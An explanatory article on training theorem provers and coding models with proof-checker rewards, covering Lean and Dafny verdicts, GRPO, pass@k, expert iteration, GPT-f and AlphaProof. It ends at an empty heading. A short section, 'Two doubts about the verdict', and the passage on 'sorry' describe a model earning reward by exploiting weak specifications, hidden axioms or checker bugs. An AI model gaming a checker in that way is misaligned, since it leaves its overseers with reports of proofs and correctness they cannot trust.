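# Proof-checker feedback as a training reward for theorem provers and coding models

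## What does a proof checker check, and how does its verdict become a reward?

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules. One of the best known is Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. People write definitions, statements and proofs in Lean, and it checks them. The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura started the project in 2013. According to a talk from the non-profit that develops Lean, more than 750 contributors had formalised over 270,000 theorems by June 2026.

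For software, a programmer writes down what a program must guarantee, and a program verifier tries to prove that the program meets that guarantee for every possible input. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, Verus verifies Rust programs, and Nagini verifies Python programs. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), verifiers find more of the proof automatically than proof assistants do, but they let users express less.

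Both tools are attractive for training language models because neither needs a person to judge the result. The model writes a proof or a program, the tool accepts or rejects it, and a training algorithm makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from Lean's verdicts, as Tan recounts, and reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

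### A Lean theorem, from statement to verdict

The theorem below follows an example in Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the project's textbook, with the names changed.

```lean
theorem first_again (A B : Prop) (ha : A) (hb : B) : A ∧ B ∧ A := by
  apply And.intro
  · exact ha
  · apply And.intro
    · exact hb
    · exact ha
```

The first line states the theorem. A and B stand for any two propositions, `ha` is a proof of A, `hb` is a proof of B, and the claim after the last colon is "A and B and A". Lean treats a proposition as a type, in the way that "integer" is the type of the number 3, and Lean's textbook introduces proofs this way. A proof of a proposition is an object of that type, so proving the theorem means constructing an object of type A ∧ B ∧ A.

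Everything after `by` is a list of tactics, which are commands for constructing that object. The rule `And.intro` makes a proof of "X and Y" out of a proof of X and a proof of Y, so applying it splits the goal into A and B ∧ A. The command `exact ha` closes the goal A with the proof already at hand. A second use of `And.intro` splits B ∧ A, the last two lines close what remains, and no goals are left. Out of these steps Lean assembles a proof term:

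```lean
fun A B ha hb => ⟨ha, hb, ha⟩
```

This is a function that takes two propositions and a proof of each, and returns a bundle of the three proofs in the required order. A shorter script, with two tactic lines instead of five, produces exactly the same term.

Two parts of Lean share this work. The front end parses the text, expands abbreviations, runs the tactics and fills in whatever the writer left implicit to produce a term in a much simpler core language. Lean's reference manual calls this step elaboration. The kernel then checks the finished term, and no theorem enters Lean's record of established results by the ordinary route until it passes. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own kernels, explains that the kernel decides by working out the type of the proof term from fixed rules and comparing it with the type in the statement. In the example, `ha` has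 type A and the pair of `hb` and `ha` has type B ∧ A, so the whole bundle has type A ∧ B ∧ A, which is what the theorem claims. The kernel would reject the bundle ⟨hb, ha, hb⟩ because its type would be B ∧ A ∧ B.

A correct kernel rejects a bad term, however complicated or faulty the tactic that produced it or the language model that chose the tactic. Lean's developers keep the kernel small because this guarantee depends on its correctness. The official kernel is written in C++, and programmers have written independent versions in Rust and in Lean itself, so that a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug in one of them. Kernels do have bugs, and models that search hard for proofs the kernel will accept may run into them. Anyone who uses Lean without exporting the proof to an outside checker also relies on the front end to give the kernel the statement that the text appears to make.

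Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, for unwritten proofs. The front end turns it into an axiom, an unproved assumption, and prints a warning. A theorem that depends on someone else's unfinished lemma can therefore look complete. Lean's manual recommends printing the list of axioms a theorem uses and checking that it contains only the three standard ones. A training pipeline must accept a proof only if it passes this check and produces no error messages.

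### A Dafny method, from specification to solver

The Dafny example is a linear search that returns the first position of the number `key` in an array, or the array's length if `key` is absent. It is adapted from an example that *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses to explain its training tasks.

```dafny
method Search(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (pos: int)
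  ensures 0 <= pos <= a.Length
  ensures pos < a.Length ==> a[pos] == key
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < pos ==> a[k] != key
{
  pos := 0;
  while pos < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= pos <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < pos ==> a[k] != key
  {
    if a[pos] == key { return; }
    pos := pos + 1;
  }
}
```

The three `ensures` lines are postconditions, statements that must be true when the method returns, and together they form the specification. They require that the result is between 0 and the length, that the key is at the result's index if the result is less than the length, and that the key does not appear at any earlier index. The two `invariant` lines are proof annotations, which don't affect what the program does when it runs. A verifier needs them because it can't check every pass individually when a loop might run any number of times. A loop invariant is a condition that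 holds when the loop is entered and after every pass. Once Dafny has proved both, it can rely on the invariant being true after the loop ends.

From the annotated program the verifier derives a list of proof obligations. For this method the important ones are these:

| What the verifier must prove | What it may assume | Why it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The invariants hold on entry | `pos` is 0 | 0 is within bounds, and there are no earlier positions |
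| Reading `a[pos]` is legal | The invariants, and `pos` < length | `pos` is a valid position |
| One pass preserves the invariants | The invariants, `pos` < length, and `a[pos]` differs from the key | The new stretch is the old one plus a position just examined |
| The postconditions hold at the early return | The invariants, `pos` < length, and `a[pos]` equals the key | The key is at `pos` and nowhere earlier |
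| The postconditions hold after the loop | The invariants, and `pos` ≥ length | `pos` equals the length, and every position has been ruled out |
| The loop ends | The invariants | Length minus `pos` shrinks at each pass and cannot fall below 0 |

*A Toolkit for Automated Testing of Dafny* describes how Dafny translates the program into an intermediate language called Boogie, which proves the obligations with Z3. Z3 is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of logical formulas true together. To prove a goal from some facts, the verifier gives Z3 the facts and the negation of the goal. If no values make them all true, the goal follows from the facts.

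For example, when the solver checks the second postcondition after the loop has ended, the facts include `pos` ≥ length. The negation of the goal is that `pos` < length and `a[pos]` differs from the key. `pos` can't be both below the length and at least as large as it, so the solver finds the combination unsatisfiable, which proves the obligation for arrays of every size and content.

If we delete the two invariants and leave the code unchanged, the solver can assume only that `pos` ≥ length after the loop. The values `pos` = 5 and length = 3 satisfy that condition but violate the first postcondition. No real run could produce these values, but the remaining facts don't rule them out. Dafny's official guide shows the same effect on a version of the search that returns −1 for a missing key. Without invariants, the verifier reports an error even though the method's code is correct.

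Lean's kernel checks a finished proof, whereas Dafny's solver receives hints and has to find the proof. Dafny also relies on more software being correct, since an error in the translation, in Boogie or in Z3 could let a false claim through. The speaker in the June 2026 Lean talk calls Dafny's trusted base "vast", which is a fair description, although the speaker represents a competing project.

### Acceptance, rejection and timeout

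A sound checker never accepts anything false. If it accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms, or the program meets its specification on all inputs, and no later test can show otherwise.

Rejection carries far less information, because the statement may be false, or it may be true and the proof attempt inadequate. If the loop in `Search` is changed to stop one element early, for example, the second postcondition is false whenever the key is absent. The missing invariants were a case of the second kind, and Dafny's guide has a simpler one, in which a loop counts `i` from 0 up to `n`. The assertion that `i` equals `n` after the loop is true, but Dafny rejects it when the only invariant is 0 ≤ `i` and accepts it when the invariant is 0 ≤ `i` ≤ `n`. Establishing that a statement is false requires an accepted proof of its negation.

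A timeout means only that the tool did not finish within its limit. Small differences in how a statement is written can determine whether the tool times out. Dafny's documentation gives three lemmas that all express the same fact, that clearing the lowest bit of a 32-bit number never makes it larger. Dafny proves the version that uses only bit patterns. It also proves the version that starts from an integer, but this takes about seven times as much computation. It fails to prove the version that also converts the result back to an integer.

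According to the same documentation, a proof may go through once and then fail after a trivial edit, because the solver makes many arbitrary choices as it searches, and even the names and order of definitions can influence them. A training run that limits the solver's time in seconds may also score the same program differently when the machine is busy, so Tan's description of feedback from Lean, Dafny and Verus as deterministic needs a qualification for verifiers built on an SMT solver. Z3's own count of the work it has done is repeatable for one build on one type of machine, but elapsed time is not. As long as the checker is sound, this variation can make a correct proof lose its reward but cannot make an incorrect one gain it.

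### Why no procedure settles every case

Better engineering would reduce the number of timeouts but could never eliminate them. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, but in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each showed that no procedure can decide whether a proof exists for every statement of first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists". A program that lists all possible proofs would eventually find one for any valid statement, but it might search forever if the statement is not valid. There is no general way to tell whether an unfinished search will eventually succeed.

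Dafny inherits this limit because its specifications may use "for all" and "there exists" freely. Arithmetic that multiplies one variable by another is also undecidable in general, so the solver uses heuristics and often fails to reach an answer. Lean's users face this difficulty mainly when searching for a proof, although according to Lean's manual, carefully constructed input can make even the kernel's type checking run forever. Mathematics poses a further obstacle, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of mechanical rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic has statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Every training system therefore has to limit each attempt and specify what happens when an attempt reaches the limit.

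### The verdict as a number

The usual decision is the simplest one. For a problem x and an attempt y,

r(x, y) = 1 if the checker accepts y as a solution of x within the limit, and r(x, y) = 0 otherwise.

The reward is 0 for a false statement, a proof with one step missing, a file that does not compile, or a correct program that ran out of time. Some researchers also give partial credit based on the error messages, but they use the pass-or-fail reward as the baseline.

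Other automatic rewards make different mistakes. Unit tests run a program on selected inputs, so a wrong program can pass. The faulty `Search` that stops one element early returns the right position for every key in the array, so it would get full reward from a test suite that includes no absent keys, but Dafny rejects it. The correct search without invariants would pass every test but get no reward from Dafny. A learned reward model, a second neural network trained to predict the quality of an answer, is not tied to particular inputs, but it only approximates correctness. Ma and colleagues note that optimising against one drifts towards outputs that score well without being right. Final-answer matching, common in training on school and competition mathematics, compares the last number with a stored solution. It ignores the reasoning, and it has nothing to compare when the task is to prove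 something.

### How the number changes the model

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. For a language model, an action can be a whole attempt, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model with its current parameters θ writes attempt y for problem x. Suppose the model writes a valid proof of a theorem with probability 0.2 and a broken one with probability 0.8. If a valid proof earns a reward of 1 and a broken one earns 0, the expected reward J is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. Training aims to raise the average expected reward over many problems.

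The checker cannot supply a slope to climb, because its verdict jumps from 0 to 1 with nothing in between. A policy gradient method gets round this by adjusting the probabilities of attempts instead:

∇J = average over sampled attempts of r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make attempt y more likely. The algorithm samples an attempt and moves the parameters along its gradient, in proportion to the reward. For example, if a model has a single parameter θ and samples the valid proof with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), a probability of 0.2 corresponds to θ = −1.39. When the model samples the valid proof, the reward is 1 and the gradient is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. One step at a learning rate of 1 then raises θ to −0.59 and the probability of the valid proof to about 0.36. When the model samples the broken proof, the reward is 0 and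 θ does not change.

Leaving failures without any effect is wasteful, and the updates are noisy. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from each reward, so that an attempt counts as good or bad relative to what one could expect on that problem. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, obtains the baseline by sampling a group of G attempts at the same problem. The advantage of attempt i, which takes the place of its raw reward, is

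Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. If the checker accepts 2 attempts out of 8, then μ = 0.25 and σ = √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each accepted attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each rejected one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the two accepted proofs more likely and the six failures less likely, and over the group the advantages add up to zero.

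Dividing by σ gives extra weight to the rarer verdict in a group. If only 1 of 8 attempts is accepted, its advantage is about 2.65. If 7 of 8 are accepted, each accepted attempt gets only 0.38 and the rejected one gets −2.65. If all 8 attempts have the same verdict, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

The model writes an attempt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and in the usual form of GRPO every token in an attempt shares the attempt's advantage. A good opening step in a failed proof is therefore penalized along with the mistake that made the proof fail. GRPO also limits the size of each change to a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, if a token in an accepted proof began with probability 0.10, GRPO stops raising its probability once it passes 0.12. Tan trains models in Dafny with GRPO and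 some of its variants. Ma and colleagues also use GRPO, but each member of their groups is a whole working session in which the model may consult the verifier many times.

Researchers usually report the outcome as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is accepted. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with p = 0.05 has a pass@1 of 5 per cent and a pass@32 of about 81 per cent. In practice p is unknown, so researchers draw n attempts, count the c accepted ones, and calculate how often a random choice of k of the n attempts would include at least one accepted attempt. This estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 8 attempts are accepted, the estimated pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79.

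A benchmark score averages this over all problems, which can hide differences between models. Suppose one model always proves the first of two theorems and never the second, while another proves each half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50 per cent, but with four attempts the first model still scores 50 per cent and the second about 94. A high pass@k is useful when a checker is available, because the checker can pick out the successful attempt. Tan mentions that Goedel-Prover, an openly available theorem prover, tried up to 25,600 candidates on its hardest problems.

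### Two doubts about the verdict

A model might earn the reward without solving the intended problem. The mathematics above reinforces any output that receives r = 1, but the verdict covers only the formal statement, and is reliable only if the checking software has no flaws. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) notes that verification results are only as trustworthy as the specification. A model trained to get its output accepted might find a specification that requires too little, or an assumption that the pipeline fails to detect.

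The reward may also come too rarely to teach the model anything. Ma and colleagues observe that an untrained model nearly always fails when it has to write a program together with its proof, and that a proof one step short of completion scores the same as a file that does not compile.

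## How does expert iteration turn accepted proofs into training data?

In expert iteration, the model attempts many theorems, the checker picks out the valid proofs, and the model trains on them as it would on human-written proofs. The improved model can then prove some theorems it couldn't before, which provides new training data for another round. The method dates from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes the "expert" in that original version as a search procedure guided by the model, which finds better answers than the model would alone. The model then learns to imitate those answers. With a proof checker, even plain repeated sampling can serve as the expert, because the accepted attempts are better than the average attempt.

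### The loop

The loop needs a base model θ₀ and a set of formal statements, with or without proofs. Most systems also start with some human-written proofs.

1. Let the current model attempt each statement one or more times.
2. Run the checker on every attempt and keep the ones it accepts.
3. Remove duplicates, including copies of proofs from earlier rounds.
4. Add the remaining proofs to the training data.
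5. Train on the enlarged data, starting either from the current model or again from θ₀.
6. Go back to step 1 with the new model, and stop when a round brings little improvement.

Step 5 is ordinary supervised learning, which changes the parameters so that the proofs in the data become more probable.

Without step 3, easy theorems would dominate the data. A theorem that the model proves half the time yields about eight proofs from 16 attempts, many of them identical, while a hard theorem yields one at best. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, removed duplicates across all rounds and found this important for keeping the process stable. Choosing among different proofs of the same theorem can also help. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, tested this in Metamath, a formal language whose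 only rule is substitution. Training on only the shortest proof of each theorem, instead of every proof found, raised the share of validation theorems solved from 57.4 to 68.6 per cent.

### How close is this to a policy gradient?

Rejected attempts drop out of the policy gradient because their reward is 0. For N attempts at a problem x, what remains is

(1/N) × sum over accepted attempts of ∇ log π(y | x)

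Supervised training on the accepted proofs maximises the sum of their log π(y | x). The gradient of that sum is the same sum of ∇ log π(y | x) as in the policy gradient, apart from the factor 1/N, which affects only the step size. One supervised step on fresh accepted samples is therefore a policy gradient step for a 0/1 reward with no baseline. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) makes this connection for a similar loop, in which a model trains on its own written reasoning whenever that reasoning leads to the right answer.

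The equivalence holds only for the first step, because after that the parameters have changed and the samples still come from the old model. A policy gradient method would then draw new samples, whereas expert iteration usually takes many steps on the same batch. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) notes that a model can overfit to such a finite pool.

Retraining from θ₀ is a bigger departure, since one model produces the samples and a different one learns from them. The target is the current model's distribution restricted to accepted proofs, and training fits the base model to it. A perfect fit would raise the success rate on every solved statement to 1 in a single round. Singh and colleagues analyse the procedure as expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between building a target and fitting a model to it. They restarted from the base model because this worked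 about as well on mathematics and programming problems as continuing from the latest model, and transferred much better to other tasks.

Even with fresh samples, the way a loop weights its problems determines what it optimises. Let p be the model's success probability on a problem. The plain gradient raises the average of p. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that a loop which averages over the accepted proofs of each problem separately, and skips problems that have none, raises something close to the average of log p. With M attempts, their result gives an expected step of

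(1 − (1 − p)^M) × ∇ log p

If two problems have acceptance probabilities p = 0.5 and p = 0.05, each with its own parameter θ and p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), the plain gradient is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for the easier problem and 0.0475 for the harder one, so the easier problem has about five times as much influence. When accepted proofs are averaged separately for each problem, the expected step is the chance of at least one accepted proof times the gradient of log p, which is 1 − p. With 16 attempts per problem, the expected steps are 0.50 and 0.53. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer log p to p, and a problem with no accepted proof contributes nothing under either weighting.

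### GPT-f

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) applied the idea to a language model that proves theorems in Metamath, whose main library holds about 38,000 proofs. The system, GPT-f, builds a proof one step at a time. The model reads a goal and proposes a step, and the checker either rejects the step or returns the subgoals that remain. A search program keeps all the open goals in a tree, picks the one the model reached with the highest probability, and samples 32 possible steps for it. It repeats this up to 128 times per search.

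In each round, GPT-f searched for new proofs of the theorems in its training set. Polu and Sutskever merged these with the human proofs, removed duplicates and retrained the model. They also trained it to predict which of the goals visited during the searches had been proved and which had remained open. This prediction, called the value function, then replaced raw probability as the guide for the next round of searches.

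The new proofs alone improved the larger of two models only slightly. With 774 million parameters, it proved 42.56 per cent of the validation theorems at the start, 43.15 per cent after two rounds with new proofs only, and 47.21 per cent after two rounds that also trained the value function, which learns from failures as well as successes. A model with 160 million parameters gained more from the proofs, rising from 34.79 to 38.34 per cent, and reached 40.70 per cent with the value function. One likely reason the new proofs helped the larger model so little is that every training theorem already had a human proof.

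With a larger search budget, the final model proved 56.22 per cent of the test theorems, compared with 21.16 per cent for the best earlier system. Expert iteration accounts for only a small part of that difference. The model was already far ahead before the first round, largely because it had been pre-trained on web text and mathematics.

### Why the statements must vary in difficulty

The loop can learn only from statements that the model sometimes proves. For three statements of different difficulty and 16 attempts at each, the figures are:

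| Success rate per attempt | Expected number of accepted proofs | Chance of at least one | Attempts needed for an even chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | about 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 14 |
| 0.0005 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 1,386 |

The model always finds a proof of the first statement, but training on it would improve the model little. It proves the second in more than half of rounds and the third almost never. If a training set consisted of ten statements as hard as the third, a round would have a 92 per cent chance of producing no data.

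Training on proofs of easier statements can help the model prove the hard one. If it raises the success rate per attempt from 0.0005 to 0.01, the chance of an accepted proof in the next round rises from 0.008 to 0.15. That proof is then added to the training data and may help the model prove even harder statements.

Programs that learn games such as Go by playing against themselves get this progression automatically, because a weak player faces an equally weak opponent. Polu and colleagues point out that a theorem prover has no opponent and no obvious way to break a statement that is too hard for it into easier ones. They instead use a collection of statements at many levels of difficulty, without proofs, which they call a statement curriculum.

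They tested the idea on 5,600 inequalities from a generator that combines well-known inequalities to a chosen depth, with 800 statements at each depth from 0 to 6. The model began with proofs of 100 other inequalities, all at depth 1. Expert iteration eventually proved 6 of the 800 statements at depth 6. The starting model, given the same number of attempts but not retrained between rounds, proved none. Retraining therefore helped the model prove a few statements that repeated sampling had missed.

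Their main target was miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems with 244 validation and 244 test statements. The training statements were about 25,000 theorems from mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, together with the inequalities and 327 textbook and competition problems that the team formalised by hand. They ran eight rounds and retrained from the same base model each time. The percentages solved within eight attempts were:

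| Model | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier best | 29.3 | 29.2 |
| New model before the eight rounds | 35.5 | 31.1 |
| After eight rounds on mathlib only | 38.3 | 33.0 |
| After eight rounds on the full curriculum | 41.2 | 34.5 |

OpenAI announced the result as a rise from 29.3 to 41.2 per cent. About half of that rise came before the eight rounds of expert iteration, from changes that included new pre-training, a value function and a larger search budget. On the test set, the eight rounds added 3.4 points. Their effect looks larger when measured in attempts, since the model needed 64 attempts per problem to reach 41.2 per cent before the rounds and only eight afterwards.

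Even the mathlib theorems, which all had human proofs, yielded useful data. In the run on mathlib alone, the number of theorems the model could prove rose from 17,390 to 19,476, and the average length of its proofs fell from 4.8 steps to 4.0. Polu and colleagues estimated that retraining worked better than spending all the computation on more searches with the starting model. The full run took the equivalent of about 2,000 days on one A100 graphics processor and solved only 100 of the 327 hand-formalised problems. They take this as a sign that the curriculum had too few statements of intermediate difficulty.

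### HyperTree Proof Search

In a loop with eight rounds, every search within a round uses the same model, so newly found proofs can't improve the searches until the next round. Lample and colleagues, mostly at Meta, removed most of this delay. Their system runs many proof searches in parallel and continuously trains the model on the results. The searches load the latest model every five minutes.

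A proof is complete only when every subgoal is proved, so HyperTree Proof Search extends a whole partial proof at a time and estimates its chance of success by multiplying the estimates for its open subgoals. A step that leaves subgoals with estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 gets a value of only 0.09 because the second subgoal is unlikely to be proved. After a successful search, the steps of the shortest proof become training examples for the model. The value estimates are also trained on goals that the search failed to prove.

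On the Metamath validation theorems, a model trained only on human proofs solved 65.4 per cent with 32 searches per theorem, and Lample and colleagues report 82.6 per cent with online training. The higher figure counts every theorem the system proved at least once during online training, when it repeatedly attempted the validation theorems without seeing their human proofs. This is a fair measure for someone who wants as many proofs as possible from a fixed list of unproved statements. Extra attempts do not explain the gain, because in a smaller experiment the model without online training stalled at 66 per cent with the same number of attempts, while the model with it passed 74 per cent. The test result is a better measure of performance on theorems the system never attempted in training, and it rose from 61.2 to 72.4 per cent with 32 searches per theorem.

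Lample and colleagues also varied the time between updates, using a simpler system for proving mathematical identities. Updating every five minutes gave better results than updating every hour or every six hours, and they concluded that online training beats expert iteration. But all these versions learned their proof steps by imitating successful proofs, so the experiment shows the benefit of fresh data but doesn't test whether a method that also penalises failed attempts would do better.

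### Recent provers and comparisons with reinforcement learning

Expert iteration is still in use, often alongside reinforcement learning. *OptProver* (2026) describes a Lean prover for optimisation theory whose score rose sharply in the first round and less in later rounds. The arithmetic above would predict this, because the first round collects most of the easy proofs and leaves mainly statements like the third in the table. A single round can still help a prover that has already been trained extensively. For *FormalML* (2025), researchers sampled eight proofs for each of 88,174 Lean problems and trained two of that year's provers on the accepted ones. This clearly improved both provers' success on the first attempt.

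*Compile to Compress* (2026) uses the loop to teach repair. When Lean rejects a proof, the model revises it until Lean accepts a version or the budget runs out. Successful sequences of revisions, including the failed attempts they started from, become training examples for repair. Proofs that Lean accepts on the first try become examples of direct proving. The model's mistakes change as it improves, so each new round gives it practice on the kinds of errors it now makes.

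Few studies directly compare expert iteration with online reinforcement learning, and their results are mixed. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) compares two models that shorten existing Lean proofs. One had three rounds of expert iteration, and the other had two rounds followed by online reinforcement learning. The model with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per proof, while the model with three rounds of expert iteration did better with 32. Both models began with expert iteration, so the experiment compares two ways to continue training from there.

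*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports an older comparison on school mathematics problems written in ordinary English. Expert iteration was more accurate in most settings than proximal policy optimisation, which GRPO is based on, but it used roughly ten times as many sampled solutions. The extra samples would matter more for a prover, because Lean has to check every one. Neither experiment had models prove new theorems from scratch, so it is still unclear which of the two methods is better for that task.

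## How do reinforcement learning systems train provers on Lean's verdict?

Expert iteration trains a model to imitate proofs that Lean accepted, usually in rounds. Reinforcement learning systems collect new verdicts as the model changes, and many also make rejected attempts less likely. AlphaProof picks one tactic at a time and searches through the resulting proof states. Kimina-Prover, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Leanabell-Prover-V2 reason in ordinary language, write a whole Lean proof without a search tree, and learn from whether Lean accepts it.

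Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof after it solved problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the full method in *Nature* as *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

### AlphaProof's network and tree search

AlphaProof's design comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Lean's tactic state, which lists the open goals and the hypotheses available for each, replaces the board position, and each move is a single tactic. A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads the tactic state as text, proposes six tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Before reinforcement learning, the network trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in mathlib.

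The search tests the network's proposals in Lean. Each pass, called a simulation, works as follows:

1. Start at the theorem and follow promising tactics down the tree to a state that the search has not yet explored.
2. Have the network propose six tactics for that state and run them in Lean. Discard those that fail and merge those that lead to the same state.
3. Pass the network's estimate for the new state back up the path, where it affects the choices in later simulations.

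In step 1, the search chooses the tactic a with the highest score at each state s:

Q(s, a) + c(s) × π(a | s)^(1/τ) × √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)

Q(s, a) is higher when the rest of the proof looks shorter. N(s) counts all the tries from state s and N(s, a) counts the tries of tactic a, so a tactic's score rises as the search tries the others. The factor c(s) sets the weight of exploration, and π is the probability that the network assigns to the tactic. Hubert and colleagues set τ to 200, which makes π almost irrelevant here. A tactic with probability 0.01 still gets about 98 per cent of the bonus it would get with probability 1. The network's preferences matter mainly because an unlikely tactic rarely appears among the six proposals.

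When a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, the program must prove all of them. It works on the unproved subgoal that looks hardest, since one impossible subgoal would make work on the others useless. The program can restore any earlier proof state, so unlike a chess player it never has to commit to a move. It searches a single tree until it finds a proof or reaches its limit on simulations.

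### A reward of −1 per tactic

AlphaProof gives a reward of −1 for every tactic, rather than the 1 or 0 described earlier. The attempt ends when Lean accepts the complete proof or the budget runs out. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given state onwards. It therefore equals minus the number of tactics still to come, so maximising it means finding the shortest proof.

Hubert and colleagues count only the tactics in the longest branch when a state has several subgoals. If an opening tactic produces two subgoals that take 3 and 5 more tactics, the return is −(1 + 5) = −6, although the whole proof has nine tactics. If the opening tactic instead split the same work into 4 and 4, the return would be −5. The rule gives a higher return to tactics that divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

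The search gives each tactic a value Q = 0.99^(n − 1), where n is the estimated number of remaining steps, including that tactic. A tactic that finishes the proof has Q = 1, one that leaves ten more steps has Q ≈ 0.90, and one that leaves a hundred has Q ≈ 0.37.

AlphaProof discards failed attempts. It trains its network to predict the tactics in successful proofs, by the same supervised method as in expert iteration, and trains the step estimate on the same proofs. GPT-f and HyperTree Proof Search, by contrast, also trained their value estimates on goals that the search had failed to prove. AlphaProof's learning rule is therefore closer to a continuous form of expert iteration than to GRPO, and the −1 reward affects training only indirectly, by influencing which proofs the search finds.

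### Eighty million statements to prove or disprove

Hubert and colleagues collected about 1 million problems in natural language and translated them into about 80 million Lean statements, many for each problem, to supply theorems for training. The translator was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's general-purpose language model, fine-tuned for autoformalisation. Its training began with about 2,500 problems that experts had formalised by hand.

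In a test on 50 representative IMO problems, the translator produced a correct statement for 60 per cent. Errors matter less in training than in a benchmark, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that may be provable or refutable. AlphaProof tries to prove the statement in half of its attempts, and in the other half tries to disprove it by searching for a proof of its negation. A false statement can therefore produce training data, whereas a system that only tries to prove statements would always fail on it.

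A scheduler, which the paper calls the matchmaker, selects the statements AlphaProof attempts. It gives a weight of 1 to new statements and those with a mixed record over recent attempts. The weight falls to 0.1 if a statement remains unsolved after eight attempts, and to 0.001 if AlphaProof has proved it twelve times in a row. It removes disproved statements. The limit on simulations starts at 250 and grows by 17 per cent with each recent failure. It reaches about 1,200 after ten failures and cannot exceed 16,000.

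The main loop then runs as follows:

1. The scheduler sends statements, each with a limit and an instruction to prove or disprove, to many machines.
2. Each machine runs one tree search with the current network.
3. The machines report the outcomes to the scheduler and send accepted proofs and disproofs to a store of up to 60 million steps.
4. The learner updates the network on batches with 90 per cent of their steps from this store and 10 per cent from mathlib.

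The loop made about 1 million updates and used about 80,000 TPU days, where a TPU day is one of Google's machine-learning chips running for a day. Translating the problems used about 100,000 TPU days, and the supervised training on mathlib used about 10.

Performance on problems outside the training set improved steadily from the supervised model's level. Later networks also needed less search. The final network solved about 30 per cent of historical IMO problems with 300 simulations, while networks from early in the run solved fewer even with far more simulations. This is good evidence that the loop taught the network to choose better tactics. Hubert and colleagues also removed source documents that closely resembled the test problems, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation.

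### Test-time reinforcement learning

When ordinary search can't solve a problem, AlphaProof can train further on that problem and variants of it. A Gemini model writes the variants in Lean, guided by examples from a collection of 791 problem-variant pairs. Some variants simplify or generalise the problem, and others state a lemma that might help. For example, a hard inequality in four variables could lead to versions with two variables equal or with a weaker bound. A program also systematically changes the hypotheses and the goal. The process repeats from promising variants for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands of variants.

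A copy of the main network then trains in the same loop on the target and its variants. The variants act as a statement curriculum for this one problem. AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove each variant, so nobody needs to know beforehand whether it is true. Once the system proves the target, it stops working on it.

The percentages of problems solved were:

| Method and average compute per problem | miniF2F test | Historical IMO, without geometry | PutnamBench test |
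|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

PutnamBench consists of problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates, and the test set here has 189 of them. On the two harder benchmarks, 500 TPU days of test-time training added about 15 percentage points or more to the result of a 12-hour search, but used 1,000 times as much compute. Increasing search time 360-fold, from 2 minutes to 12 hours, added 10.5 points on the IMO problems and 11.5 on the Putnam problems. If search kept improving at the same rate for each tenfold increase, another factor of 1,000 would bring it to about 56 and 53 per cent, close to the 58.3 and 56.1 per cent that test-time training reached. Search usually has diminishing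 returns, so the advantage of test-time training is probably larger than this extrapolation implies. The table doesn't include a comparison at equal compute, which would settle the matter.

AlphaProof's performance also varied greatly by subject. With 500 TPU days, it solved 75.7 per cent of the IMO problems in number theory and 72.6 per cent in algebra, but only 20.3 per cent in combinatorics. In its own IMO test, the translator similarly translated 81.3 per cent of the algebra problems correctly but only 33.3 per cent of the combinatorics problems. A shortage of good combinatorics statements may have limited the prover, although combinatorics is also hard to express and prove in Lean.

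### The 2024 olympiad

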